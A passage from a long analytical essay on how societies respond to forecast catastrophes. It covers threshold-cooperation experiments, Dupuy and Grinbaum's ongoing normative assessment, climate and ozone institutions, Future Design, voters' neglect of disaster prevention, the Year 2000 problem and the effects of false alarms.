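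A known threshold makes the game like raising the bank, because any player may hold the token that saves everyone. An uncertain threshold makes it like digging ditches. Even when the range of possible thresholds was widest, each token was worth about €2 to the ten players together, so a group acting together should have bought all 200 tokens to be safe. Everyone had the same information and could see everyone else's pledge, so these groups did not fail for lack of a shared picture.

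Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information could help a group that started out uncertain. They ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six, ten groups to a condition. Each player had $40, and a group that fell short of the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that they needed $120. The rest knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, with every amount equally likely. Halfway through, without warning, some of these groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132.

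In the end, 90% of the groups with a known threshold had paid at least $120, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain, 40% of those that got the vaguer warning and 70% of those that got the more precise one. The precise warning seems to have helped, and it clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Groups with the precise warning could have made themselves completely safe for $132, or $22 each, but only two of the ten did.

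Uncertainty harmed cooperation less in this game than the 30% figure suggests. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a perfectly united group facing the full range should have paid about $107, because paying more would have added too little safety to justify the cost. The uncertain groups paid $101 on average. Most of them fell short of $120 largely because it was too much to be worth paying, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players paid far less than would have been best for them as a group.

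### An agreed limit in place of a known one

The real threshold for dangerous climate change is far less certain than the thresholds in the games where these groups cooperated. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets become unsafe between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about 22% either side of the midpoint. The range in the more precise warning in their game was within 10% of its midpoint, and Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 145 to 155 was within about 3%.

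The location of the threshold affects each country's reasons to act. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that a large emitter such as China or the United States would serve its own interests by cutting emissions if it were confident that enough others would cut theirs to keep them all on the safe side of the threshold. If nobody knows where the threshold is, the same country can tell itself that its own cuts will probably not determine whether it is crossed.

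Governments have agreed on a limit in place of a known threshold. They settled on 2°C at Copenhagen in 2009, began to discuss 1.5°C a year later, and put both figures in the Paris Agreement, though scientists had not identified either as the point where danger begins. The limit can still be a useful focal point because, like a design flood, it lets ministries and engineers prepare for the same thing. But a country that misses it by a tenth of a degree does not suddenly suffer a heavy loss, so the limit gives it much less selfish reason to act than a known threshold would.

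Presenting an agreed limit as the point where sudden collapse begins would give people who believe it a stronger reason to stay below that limit. It would also give them a reason to distrust the next limit if the world passes the first and they see no sudden collapse. This could happen with 1.5°C of warming, which the world is now about to pass.

Enlightened doomsaying does not supply the missing threshold either. Players in these games benefited from being certain how much they had to contribute to avert disaster. Dupuy instead offers certainty that the disaster is coming. In his account it keeps a residual weight whatever people do, so no contribution can make them completely safe.

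### A disaster with no date

Some harms may have no threshold. Dupuy (2022) suggests that people should perhaps fear a long worsening of their present troubles more than a single great catastrophe. His title, *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, adapts T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang. He thinks adaptation is the most likely response to climate change and also the least cheering, because people can get used to almost any misery.

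Dupuy's example is Easter Island. In the version made famous by the American writer Jared Diamond, the islanders cut down their forest and their society collapsed. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo blame rats, which had arrived in the settlers' canoes and ate the roots of the palms. Without timber for seagoing canoes, the islanders could no longer fish in deep water, but they had enough to eat, partly because they could eat the rats. Hunt and Lipo call this a success, but Dupuy asks whether we want to live that way.

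Decline of this kind fits his own method poorly. Anders's Noah could mourn the dead because the flood had a date, and the fuller version of enlightened doomsaying involves looking back from a moment after the catastrophe. Suppose the river never bursts its banks, but the groundwater under the town rises by a centimetre a year. Cellars grow damp, a few families leave each winter, and eventually the school closes. The residents could not say which day they lost the town. The mayor would have to choose a moment to warn them about, and they could reasonably ask why she had picked that one.

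Gradual harm also weakens each person's reason to contribute. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, show mathematically that the chance of cooperation depends heavily on how the risk falls as the group contributes more. Where it falls smoothly, no single contribution is decisive. Hurlstone and colleagues report that people in experiments also cooperate less when there is no threshold than when there is one at an unknown point, so even a vague danger of sudden collapse is more useful to organisers than steady decline.

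A slow decline may also end abruptly, and Dupuy argues that people may then have good reasons to think the end is far away. He borrows a parable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor sets out in thick fog on a body of water that may be a pond, a lake or an ocean. He cannot see the far shore until he is within a day's sail of it. Vast bodies of water are rare, but much less rare than a bell curve would predict. The longer he sails without seeing land, the more likely he is to be on a vast one.

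Suppose the share of waters that take more than *x* days to cross is proportional to 1/*x*². After two days, the sailor should then expect two more on average, and after twenty days, another twenty. His estimate of the time remaining is therefore highest just before the shore appears. Dupuy thinks investors in a financial bubble are in this position. He also notes that climate scientists have been saying for many years that the world has a few years to act, so the disaster seems to recede as people approach it.

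Agreement on one picture of the disaster does not make that picture a safe guide. A whole town could share the sailor's estimate, with everyone knowing that everyone shared it, and still be taken by surprise. The parable gives the sailor a reason to keep a lookout and sail more slowly, but not to believe that the shore is near, because his estimate is correct when averaged over many voyages. Climate damage also may not follow this kind of distribution, and Dupuy's argument that it does rests mainly on an analogy with markets.

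Dupuy finds a stranger kind of agreement in an essay by the investor Peter Thiel. Suppose investors privately give the present economic order a 10% chance of surviving, and a share will be worth $100 if it survives and nothing if it doesn't. The share's expected value is $10. But the investors find collapse too horrible to include in their calculations, so they consider only futures in which the share is worth $100, and they pay nearly that much for it. On this account, fear of a future that nobody mentions leads them to coordinate on one they want, and the result is a bubble. Dupuy calls his own presentation of the idea very conjectural.

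When a decline has no distinct event, people can try to agree on one. The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan contrasts the "silent erosion" of what holds the French together with a catastrophe, and sets two dates, 2035 and 2050, for people to think towards. The town could similarly decide that the pumps must be working before the water reaches the school cellar. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment by Milinski's group, in which players had to reach an intermediate target halfway through the game. Contributions rose towards the target, dropped sharply after it, and then recovered, and the groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target. However, those players knew exactly where the final threshold lay, unlike residents watching their cellars grow damp.

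## Institutions for continuing assessment

The residents with damp cellars can agree on a date by which the pumps must be working. But the groundwater may rise faster than the engineers expected, or the residents may put off buying the pumps because the date seems far away. Somebody then has to notice and change the plan, and Dupuy and Grinbaum want institutions to do this permanently. In their method, ongoing normative assessment, institutions keep revising both the forecast and the standards by which people judge present choices.

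Dupuy and Grinbaum describe the method as a practice rather than a principle, and recommend it to everyone from a single research group to a whole society. They do not set it out in steps, but what they ask for amounts to a cycle:

1. Publish a description of the future.
2. Observe how people change their conduct in response.
3. Revise the description to allow for the change.
4. Revise the standards for judging what people do.
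5. Start again.

Suppose the river town's council announces a 26% chance of a flood within thirty years. The residents start raising their levee, while the farmers upstream build banks that send more water down to the town. The engineers recalculate the chance of a flood to account for both, and the council publishes the new figure. Until now the council has judged flood defences only by the damage they prevent to the town's houses. The farmers' banks show that protecting one place can endanger another, so the council adopts a rule that no defence may raise the water elsewhere. Under that rule, it must also assess how its own levee affects the village downstream.

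Officials who only monitor a danger update their forecasts but not their standards. Dupuy and Grinbaum also want the published description to be a fixed point, which depends partly on its wording. "A 1% chance each year" and "a 26% chance in thirty years" describe the same risk from a river, but if the second wording persuades more people to pay, the two lead to different futures. An institution therefore has to study how the public responds to its wording. It also has to time its predictions, because people do not believe very early ones and have no time to act on very late ones.

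### Why one forecast is not enough

Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that no forecast made on a single date stays valid, because the forecaster is part of the system she is forecasting. In projected time, forecast and outcome form a single loop. But people live through one day after another, so the forecaster has to keep repeating her prediction.

They support this with a theorem by Thomas Breuer that an observer inside a system can never have full information about its state. The theorem is a reason for modesty, but it doesn't show that forecasts expire, because it applies equally to an hour-old forecast and a ten-year-old one. The mayor's 16% is a counterexample to that claim, since it would remain correct as long as the river and the residents' reactions stayed the same.

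A flood forecast is worth revising regularly, because families move in who have never seen the river high, levees settle, and hydrologists find errors in old measurements. Small revisions are preferable, since abrupt ones can set off swings between alarm and calm.

The case for continuous assessment is stronger when nobody can describe a technology's behaviour before building it. In their article on nanotechnology, one version of which is dated winter 2004, Dupuy and Grinbaum start from the mathematician John von Neumann's 1948 conjecture that, for some very complex structures, the simplest way to describe what they do is to describe the structures themselves. If so, engineers cannot first specify the behaviour and then check a design against it. As an example of engineers handing over part of the work, Dupuy and Grinbaum give a transistor that scientists in Israel built in 2003, using DNA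 as a scaffold to put carbon nanotubes in place. A single assessment before the work began would miss whatever the engineers discovered along the way.

Dupuy and Grinbaum admitted that most nanotechnology at the time consisted of new materials, whose main danger was toxicity. Toxicologists can test a material before anyone sells it. But they argued that the ambitions behind a technology also have ethical effects, whether or not engineers ever realise them. Their example of the method in use is again the London police chief rather than a laboratory that published an image of the future and then changed course, so the article extends the argument for the method to a new field without testing it there.

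### Gauguin and the coloured balls

The assessment is normative because it includes judgements about whether people are choosing well. Dupuy and Grinbaum think these judgements can properly depend on what happens later, and explain this by contrasting a bet with a painter's decision.

An urn holds a very large number of balls, two thirds of them black and one third white. A player bets on a colour and then draws a ball. She should bet on black every time, which wins about 67% of her bets. If she bet on white at random a third of the time, she would win only 5/9, or about 56%. Sometimes she will draw a white ball and lose, but her choice was not a bad one, because new information cannot change whether a past bet was rational.

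The painter comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who used the term "moral luck" for cases where factors outside a person's control affect how others should judge him morally. Williams imagined a man loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his wife and children to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will produce anything great. Williams argued that only later success could justify the decision, so nobody can tell at the time whether it is justified.

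Dupuy and Grinbaum compare humanity's position to Gauguin's. Humanity has acquired enormous powers without knowing whether they will end in catastrophe, and only the outcome can justify that choice. People today cannot know how this choice will be judged, but they know the judgment will depend on facts that only their descendants will have. They can therefore try to ensure that nobody ever has to say "too late!"

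The nanotechnology article uses the example of a driver instead. A man drives home drunk in the rain, brakes too late at a red light and skids over a pedestrian crossing. If the crossing is empty, he only gets a fright, but if a child is on it, he kills her. The law treats the two cases differently, and Dupuy and Grinbaum say morality does too. They hold that even if he had been sober and driving carefully, a death would change how he and others judged his conduct.

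The careful driver is a weak example because few people would say he had driven badly, though he would feel terrible and they would think it strange if he didn't. Even the drunk driver doesn't settle the matter, since someone can hold that he was equally reckless in both cases and just luckier in one.

Williams's own account was also narrower than this use of it. If his Gauguin were injured on the voyage and never painted again, his decision to leave would be neither vindicated nor refuted. It would be refuted only if he painted and lacked the talent. Even success might not justify him to the family he abandoned. This complicates the comparison with humanity, because many of the people harmed by climate change did little to cause it.

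A larger problem is that moral luck can reward gambling. If the council leaves the old levee alone, it has a 74% chance of thirty dry years, after which people may praise it for saving 20 million euros. Councillors who expect the outcome to decide their reputation could reasonably take that chance. Dupuy and Grinbaum can avoid this conclusion by telling councillors to imagine the worst verdict rather than the most likely one, but that repeats Jonas's rule about the worst case, and moral luck adds nothing to it.

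If the council records what it knew, what it rejected and why, later reviewers can tell a bad decision from an unlucky one, and can still use the outcome to change the standard for the next decision. Engineers in the 1930s had good reasons to cool refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which, unlike the gases they replaced, did not catch fire or poison people. The later discovery that CFCs destroy ozone does not mean those engineers were careless, but it gave their successors a reason to check whether any gas they released would damage the ozone layer.

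### Agreement as a test of success

Because the outcome depends partly on luck, Dupuy and Grinbaum want a test that people can apply before they know the outcome. The assessment succeeds as a procedure if all the parties agree, at all times, that they are following it correctly. The standard for following it correctly is also open to revision. Only the consequences can show whether the procedure prevents the catastrophe.

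So the parties may all agree and still fail. Dupuy and Grinbaum accept this, but it damages their proposal more than they admit. Earlier in the same article, they reject rule-based ethical theories because even good procedures, such as democratic ones, can "lead one into an abyss". That objection also applies to their own procedure. Every resident may agree that the council has published, observed and revised as it should while the levee remains a metre too low. Parties who can revise the standard may also be tempted to lower it, because agreement is easiest to reach when a procedure demands little.

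The test also gives a veto to every party that can complain, which excludes people not yet born. A company that makes money from draining the marshes upstream, for example, could make the assessment fail just by complaining about it.

The test is more useful as a warning sign. If residents suspect that the council has hidden a bad measurement, they will stop believing its forecasts, even if the forecasts are accurate.

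### Climate reports and ozone limits

None of the bodies below adopted ongoing normative assessment under that name, but each does some of its work.

| Institution | Image of the future | Who has to accept it | How the image changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Several possible climates, depending on emissions | Scientists write the reports, and governments approve the summaries | New reports every five to eight years |
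| Montreal Protocol | The ozone layer under different limits on harmful gases | Member governments | Panels report at least every four years, and governments can tighten the limits |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Several possible Finlands | Members of parliament from different parties | A government report and a reply from parliament in each term |
| Wales's future generations law | Seven goals for a Wales people want | Ministers and other public bodies | Regular indicators and reports on trends, and a commissioner's review every five years |

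The United Nations set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess climate research. Government delegates go through the main summaries line by line with the scientists, so officials from countries with opposed interests accept the same text. By 2023 the IPCC had completed six full rounds of reports.

The IPCC's descriptions of the future change partly because people's conduct does. In 2021 its scientists noted that recent developments in energy had made the highest emissions scenarios look unlikely. The IPCC has also helped governments revise their standards. After adopting the Paris Agreement in 2015, governments asked it to compare 1.5°C of warming with higher levels, and its 2018 report made 1.5°C a common measure of climate policy.

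In *Minding Futures*, Adam (2004) criticises governments for asking science to settle disputes about unprecedented dangers, because scientists project the future from a known past. The IPCC partly answers this criticism by stating how confident its scientists are in each main finding and by using physical models as well as past trends. It still offers scenarios rather than one future that everyone takes as given. Dupuy and Grinbaum wanted something in between, quoting an editorial comment in a climate journal that called for a description "more than a scenario but less than a forecast".

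For most of its history the IPCC came close to meeting their test of agreement. Governments disputed particular sentences but accepted the procedure and approved the results. Over the same period, the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60%. Emissions might have risen faster without the reports, but agreement on the procedure did not stop the rise. The agreement weakened in January 2026, when the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC.

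The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, connects assessment more directly to action. Separate panels assess the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the available substitutes. Governments can then tighten the limits on any gas the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but a large enough majority can decide. The new limit binds every member about six months later, without further ratification. Adding a new gas takes longer because each country has to ratify the change.

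In 1987 the industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996. New evidence about the ozone layer and cheaper substitutes helped them agree to these changes. This is close to the cycle that Dupuy and Grinbaum describe, since the first limits encouraged companies to develop substitutes, which in turn made stricter limits seem reasonable. But the governments compared the results of different limits and chose among them, rather than regarding the loss of the ozone layer as fated.

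### Finland and Wales

The Finnish parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its seventeen members are all serving politicians. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the future and the committee drafts parliament's reply. Between reports, the committee chooses its own subjects, often new technologies. Through this work, politicians from rival parties spend time on the same long-term questions. Parliament has kept the committee through many changes of government, but the committee rarely handles bills and cannot block them, so its effect on policy is hard to trace.

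In Wales, an act of 2015 sets seven goals for the country, including a resilient environment and a more equal society, and requires public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards, to work towards them. The goals describe a wanted future, closer to Massé's plan than to Noah's flood. An independent commissioner advises the public bodies and reviews their conduct. They must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations, but can refuse to follow them if they give reasons.

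The best-known decision linked to the act came in 2019, when the Welsh first minister cancelled a motorway around Newport. The commissioner had opposed the road as incompatible with the act's goals. The first minister cited both its cost and its environmental damage, so the act may have strengthened the case against the road without deciding it. In 2025 the second commissioner's five-yearly review still urged public bodies to do more to prevent problems instead of paying for the consequences. After ten years, officials had a shared standard they could cite in arguments, but the law didn't give them the power to make a reluctant body meet it.

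### Speaking for people not yet born

None of these bodies can consult future generations, who have the most years at stake. Adam observes that governments with terms of four or five years make decisions about nuclear and chemical technologies that can last for millennia and affect people "without vote, voice or advocates to speak for them". In Future Design, a movement founded by the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, some participants in a discussion play an imaginary future generation and argue on its behalf.

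In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on students at a Japanese university. Groups of three stood for successive generations, and each had ten minutes to choose between two sums to share, which were 3,600 and 2,700 yen for the first group. Taking the larger sum reduced both amounts by 900 yen for the next group. Five groups in a row would get 9,000 yen in total if they all took the larger sum and 13,500 if they all took the smaller one. Each group was still better off taking the larger sum, and later groups could not reward or punish it for its choice.

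In some groups, the researchers told one member to negotiate on behalf of future groups, although she would be paid from her own group's money like everyone else. Of these groups, 21 of 35 (60%) took the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 7 of 25 (28%) without such a member. The role also influenced the other students. In groups with such a member, 36 of the 67 ordinary members whose views were clear (54%) ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 21 of 75 students (28%) in the other groups.

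A questionnaire identified students who generally cared about fair results for others. In groups made up entirely of these students, the imaginary future member made little difference. Among the other groups, 13 of the 21 with an imaginary future member chose sustainably, while none of the 9 without one did. The numbers are small, but the role seems to help most where people's ordinary concern for others is weakest.

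Kamijo and colleagues warn that their students may have done what they thought their professors wanted. The students could also see later participants in the waiting room, which is impossible with people who will be born in 2090. One voice in three is a large share of a discussion. The sixty decisions were not fully independent, because they came from only twelve chains and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen.

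The chains also show how hard it is to keep a sacrifice going. Only one of the seven chains with imaginary future members chose sustainably all five times. Five of the seven chose sustainably in the first generation and two in the last, though with so few chains this drop may be due to chance.

Later trials have given mixed results. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them. In one, people wrote a request from the next generation to their own, then made their decision from the viewpoint of the present generation. This made them 15.8% more likely to choose sustainably. In Bangladesh, imaginary future generations changed decisions in rural areas but had little effect in cities. In another study, the exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

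Kuo and colleagues ran an online survey in Taiwan at the end of 2021, with 950 valid responses. They asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents to imagine future generations and take on their role. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11%. But the taxes were hypothetical, and respondents received the same small voucher whatever they chose. The results show a change in stated support but don't show whether people would be willing to keep paying the tax for years.

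Several Japanese towns have used Future Design in real planning. In 2015, residents of Yahaba, in northern Japan, divided into groups. Some planned as people of the present and others as people living in 2060, and the two sides then negotiated. The town has since used the method in its general planning. Such workshops show that officials and residents are willing to try the exercise, but not what the same town would have decided without it. The people who attend may also already care more about the future than their neighbours do.

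Supporters want the method used more widely. Ramakrishnan, in *The promise of future design*, reports that it is spreading in Japan and recommends it to others. United Nations University suggests that a planned UN envoy for future generations could have delegates speak as "imaginary future persons" at international meetings. Saijo (2025), in *Future design*, argues that markets, democracy and technology alone cannot deal with the present environmental crises, and hopes to bring out people's ability to put the happiness of future generations first.

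In Future Design, the speaker tells people today how someone may judge them later, which puts into practice the part of Dupuy and Grinbaum's method that moral luck was meant to explain. In a variant that Kuo and colleagues describe, participants first consider whether they feel grateful for or regret decisions that earlier generations made. They then judge present options in the same way, as if looking back from the future. Nobody has to believe that a catastrophe is fated. However, the speaker can only guess what later people will value. This was easy in the laboratory, where every later group wanted more money, but two people speaking for 2060 might disagree about whether their town should have built a nuclear power station.

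### After the first success

Some bodies for future generations did not last. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could comment on bills and ask for time to study them. When his term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him. Hungary appointed a separate ombudsman in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy's four years later. Finland's weaker committee has survived, perhaps partly because it belongs to the politicians it advises and rarely gets in their way. Such a body may have to choose between being useful and being safe from abolition or weakening, unless people outside parliament would object to losing it.

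The Montreal Protocol has lasted even though it did some harm to industry. Since the early 1990s its members have paid into a fund that helps poorer countries switch to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, which gives those countries a reason to stay. The treaty also requires regular assessments, which continue even when the ozone layer is out of the news. Scientists keep measuring the chemicals in the atmosphere instead of waiting for harm to appear. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although governments had reported almost no production. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. If governments had stopped paying for the measurements once the ozone layer began to recover, the new emissions could have gone unnoticed for years.

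In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which about two thirds of the ozone layer had disappeared by 2065. The estimate depends on a model and on assumptions about how much CFC use would have grown, but it gives voters some evidence of the damage the treaty prevented.

The ozone case is only one success, and cheap substitutes made it easier than replacing fossil fuels, so nobody can say how much each feature contributed. Under the Montreal Protocol, a limit also stays in force until governments agree to change it, whereas every generation in the Japanese experiment had to decide again. This difference is likely to matter, because Kuo and colleagues describe a study in which people hesitated to choose sustainably for fear that later generations would not continue the effort and their sacrifice would be wasted. The river town could make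 its effort continue by default if it added the cost of levee repairs to the annual water bill, so that a future council would have to vote to stop them.

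## Political obstacles

Paying for levee repairs through a charge on the water bill would make the repairs hard for a later council to stop. But a council has to introduce the charge first, and its members will want to be re-elected. They will wonder whether voters reward politicians for preventing a disaster or only for helping after one.

### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

American election results suggest that voters reward disaster relief but not prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending and natural disaster damage. They looked at changes within each county, so that its lasting party loyalties would not distort the results, and allowed for national swings.

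The president's party did better where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's share of the vote rose by about 0.77 percentage points. On average, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next election cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49 million, or just over $7 for each dollar spent. Flood defences keep working for years, and each dollar saved about $15 when later savings were included. This is an average over the projects the government chose, and the next project on its list would probably have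 saved less. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

Voters may fail to reward prevention because they cannot see a disaster that did not happen, as the retrospective version of the paradox suggests. But Healy and Malhotra's results suggest another explanation. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. They did not reward relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, although anyone could see the debris disappear. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study can't show whether voters undervalue prevention in particular or any spending that isn't paid directly to individuals.

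Mayors seem to face the same indifference. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) found that natural disasters reduced mayors' chances of re-election. It also found that prevention plans limited the harm to municipal budgets, but that voters did not reward mayors for having such plans.

People who don't vote for prevention may still want it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% said the government should put prevention first and 20% said relief. The researchers also described a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. When the researchers repeated some of the questions in 2023, after the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, people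 still put prevention first.

Survey answers don't commit respondents to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American voters approved nine of the eleven referendums (82%) on disaster preparedness that state legislatures put to them in general elections. The approval rate for legislative referendums of all kinds was 75%. With so few cases the difference means little, but the results make it unlikely that voters generally oppose paying for prevention.

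Voters' lack of information could explain why the two studies disagree. The researchers told their respondents what the governor had done, whereas real voters see relief on the news and rarely hear about a new culvert. Politicians may contribute to this because, according to 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster, which gives them little reason to publicise what they do beforehand. Healy and Malhotra's finding that large projects earned no more votes than small ones counts slightly against this explanation, but they had no data on news coverage, and a large project can still go unreported.

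If information is the difficulty, politicians can address it. In the late 1990s the American disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million through Project Impact, which involved local businesses and residents in the planning. Healy and Malhotra report that the change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher in participating counties than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because those counties may have differed in other ways.

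A disaster somewhere else can also make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In Los Angeles County, 67% voted in favour, although most of the money was for levees far to the north. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees and pumps among the top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their main concern. The second question was narrower, which explains some of the fall. Even so, the river town's council would be wise to hold its vote soon after a flood.

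### The Year 2000 problem

For decades, programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned that power supplies, banks and transport might fail. By common estimates, governments and companies spent about $300 billion checking and repairing their systems. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the experts had exaggerated the risk.

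A committee of the United States Senate called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*, but the Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money spent preparing for Y2K had been wasted. Countries such as Italy, along with many schools and small businesses, had started late and done much less, yet they also had few serious problems. He thought it would have been cheaper to leave many minor systems alone and repair them if they failed.

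The comparison with Italy is less damaging than it looks. Countries that started late could use software that manufacturers had already corrected for other customers, and some relied less on old computers. Small businesses may have benefited in the same way. The countries that spent the most may therefore have protected the others.

Individual faults are better evidence than national totals. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers elsewhere found and corrected similar errors before the deadline. Their records show that particular systems would have gone wrong, but not that civilisation would have stopped. The repairs probably prevented serious failures in old and essential systems, while many of the checks on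 less important equipment were unnecessary.

The case is also relevant to Dupuy's claim that people will not make large sacrifices to prevent an unprecedented disaster unless they believe it is coming. Nobody had lived through a failure of this kind, and most managers acted on a conditional warning that their computers would fail unless they repaired them. However, they had a fixed deadline and a known remedy, and many feared lawsuits, a combination that is rare with other dangers.

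### Alarms that come to nothing

Many people remember the Year 2000 problem as a false alarm, and sceptics now cite it when they hear a new warning. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 opinion essay, reviews a century of predicted catastrophes, including aerial bombing, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and artificial intelligence, and observes that civilisation has survived. It accepts that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning. But some of its examples are dangers that people reduced because of the warnings. The essay itself says that wealthy countries required industry to clean up its waste in the 1970s, and that substitutes replaced the gases that damage the ozone layer. Readers cannot tell from a list of disasters that didn't happen which warnings were wrong and which led people to prevent the disaster.

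The best evidence on how much false alarms reduce trust comes from weather forecasting. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the area. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although residents' estimates of how often warnings were wrong had little relation to the actual rate.

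Other studies found no such effect. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996. Officials in South Carolina had ordered people to leave before Hurricane Bertha, which came ashore in North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached less than two months later, the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people decided to leave.

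The evidence therefore supports some concern about false alarms, but not the belief that two or three will make people stop listening. People may forgive false alarms about hurricanes more readily than others, because they can see on television that the storm was real and hit somebody else. Climate forecasts and pandemic warnings do not always offer such visible proof.

The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what is at stake. The river town's levee costs a twentieth of what a flood would cost. If twenty towns each built such a levee after a warning and only one warning proved right, together they would break even. A mayor can explain this before the first dry year, so that residents don't see every dry year as evidence of a mistake.

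If no flood comes, a mayor who warned of a 26% chance of flooding within thirty years can explain that dry streets were always the likelier outcome, but a mayor who said that the flood was fated cannot. The tornado and hurricane studies examined warnings from officials who admitted that they might be wrong, so trust could fall further after a failed prophecy of certain disaster than it did in any of these studies.

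### People who gain from the present course

A company that profits from draining the marshes above the town may trust the flood forecast completely and still oppose the levee charge. *Diabolical Diagramming* raises this as the main difficulty for Dupuy, who wants people to coordinate their behaviour around one picture of the future. On climate change, those people would have to include the fossil-fuel companies, which would need to understand projected time, want to adopt it, and then cooperate with everyone else against their own interests. Other people may see how unlikely this is and give up, so the method could discourage the people it was supposed to motivate.

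Shores illustrates the point with a story by the American writer Douglas Rushkoff. Five wealthy men asked Rushkoff to talk to them about the future of technology. One was building an underground bunker, and the group spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after society collapsed and money became worthless. Unlike the people Noah had to convince, these men already believed in the catastrophe, but they had decided to survive it instead of preventing it.

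People can know about a danger and still oppose preventing it, and there is better evidence for this than the anecdote above. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues examined the global-warming projections that scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, but in public the company emphasised the uncertainty of climate science. A more vivid picture of the disaster would not have changed what the company stood to lose from preventing it.

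Shores's alternative draws on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who wrote about how the painter Francis Bacon worked. Bacon would begin a conventional picture, then throw paint at part of it or scrub it with a rag. He once began painting a bird landing in a field, but the accidental marks suggested other shapes, and by following them he ended up painting a hanging carcass, an umbrella and a bloodied skull instead. Deleuze calls such a disruption a diagram. He also describes a sea battle in which both victories remain possible while the fighting continues, and each fleet is pulling events towards its own victory.

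"Diabolical diagramming" applies this to climate politics. Campaigners would disrupt the arrangements that give fossil-fuel interests their hold over the future, choosing points from which the disruption will spread. Shores mentions advice from the protest movement Extinction Rebellion on blocking roads in a way that encourages stranded travellers to join in. Dupuy thinks that picturing time with many branches, as this approach does, makes people complacent. Shores replies that the picture is meant for people who already feel beaten. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is almost inevitable has more reason to act after learning that the outcome is still open.

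That is a good reply, and it shows that the effect of branching time depends on where people start. Complacent people may need to hear that the danger is close, while despairing people may need to hear that they can escape it. The rest of the proposal is harder to assess. Shores argues that when the odds already strongly favour catastrophe, disruption can only lower the risk. But disruption can turn the public against the cause or weaken institutions that were reducing the danger. Shores offers no evidence that small disruptions usually spread in the intended direction, and leaves the choice of actions to others.

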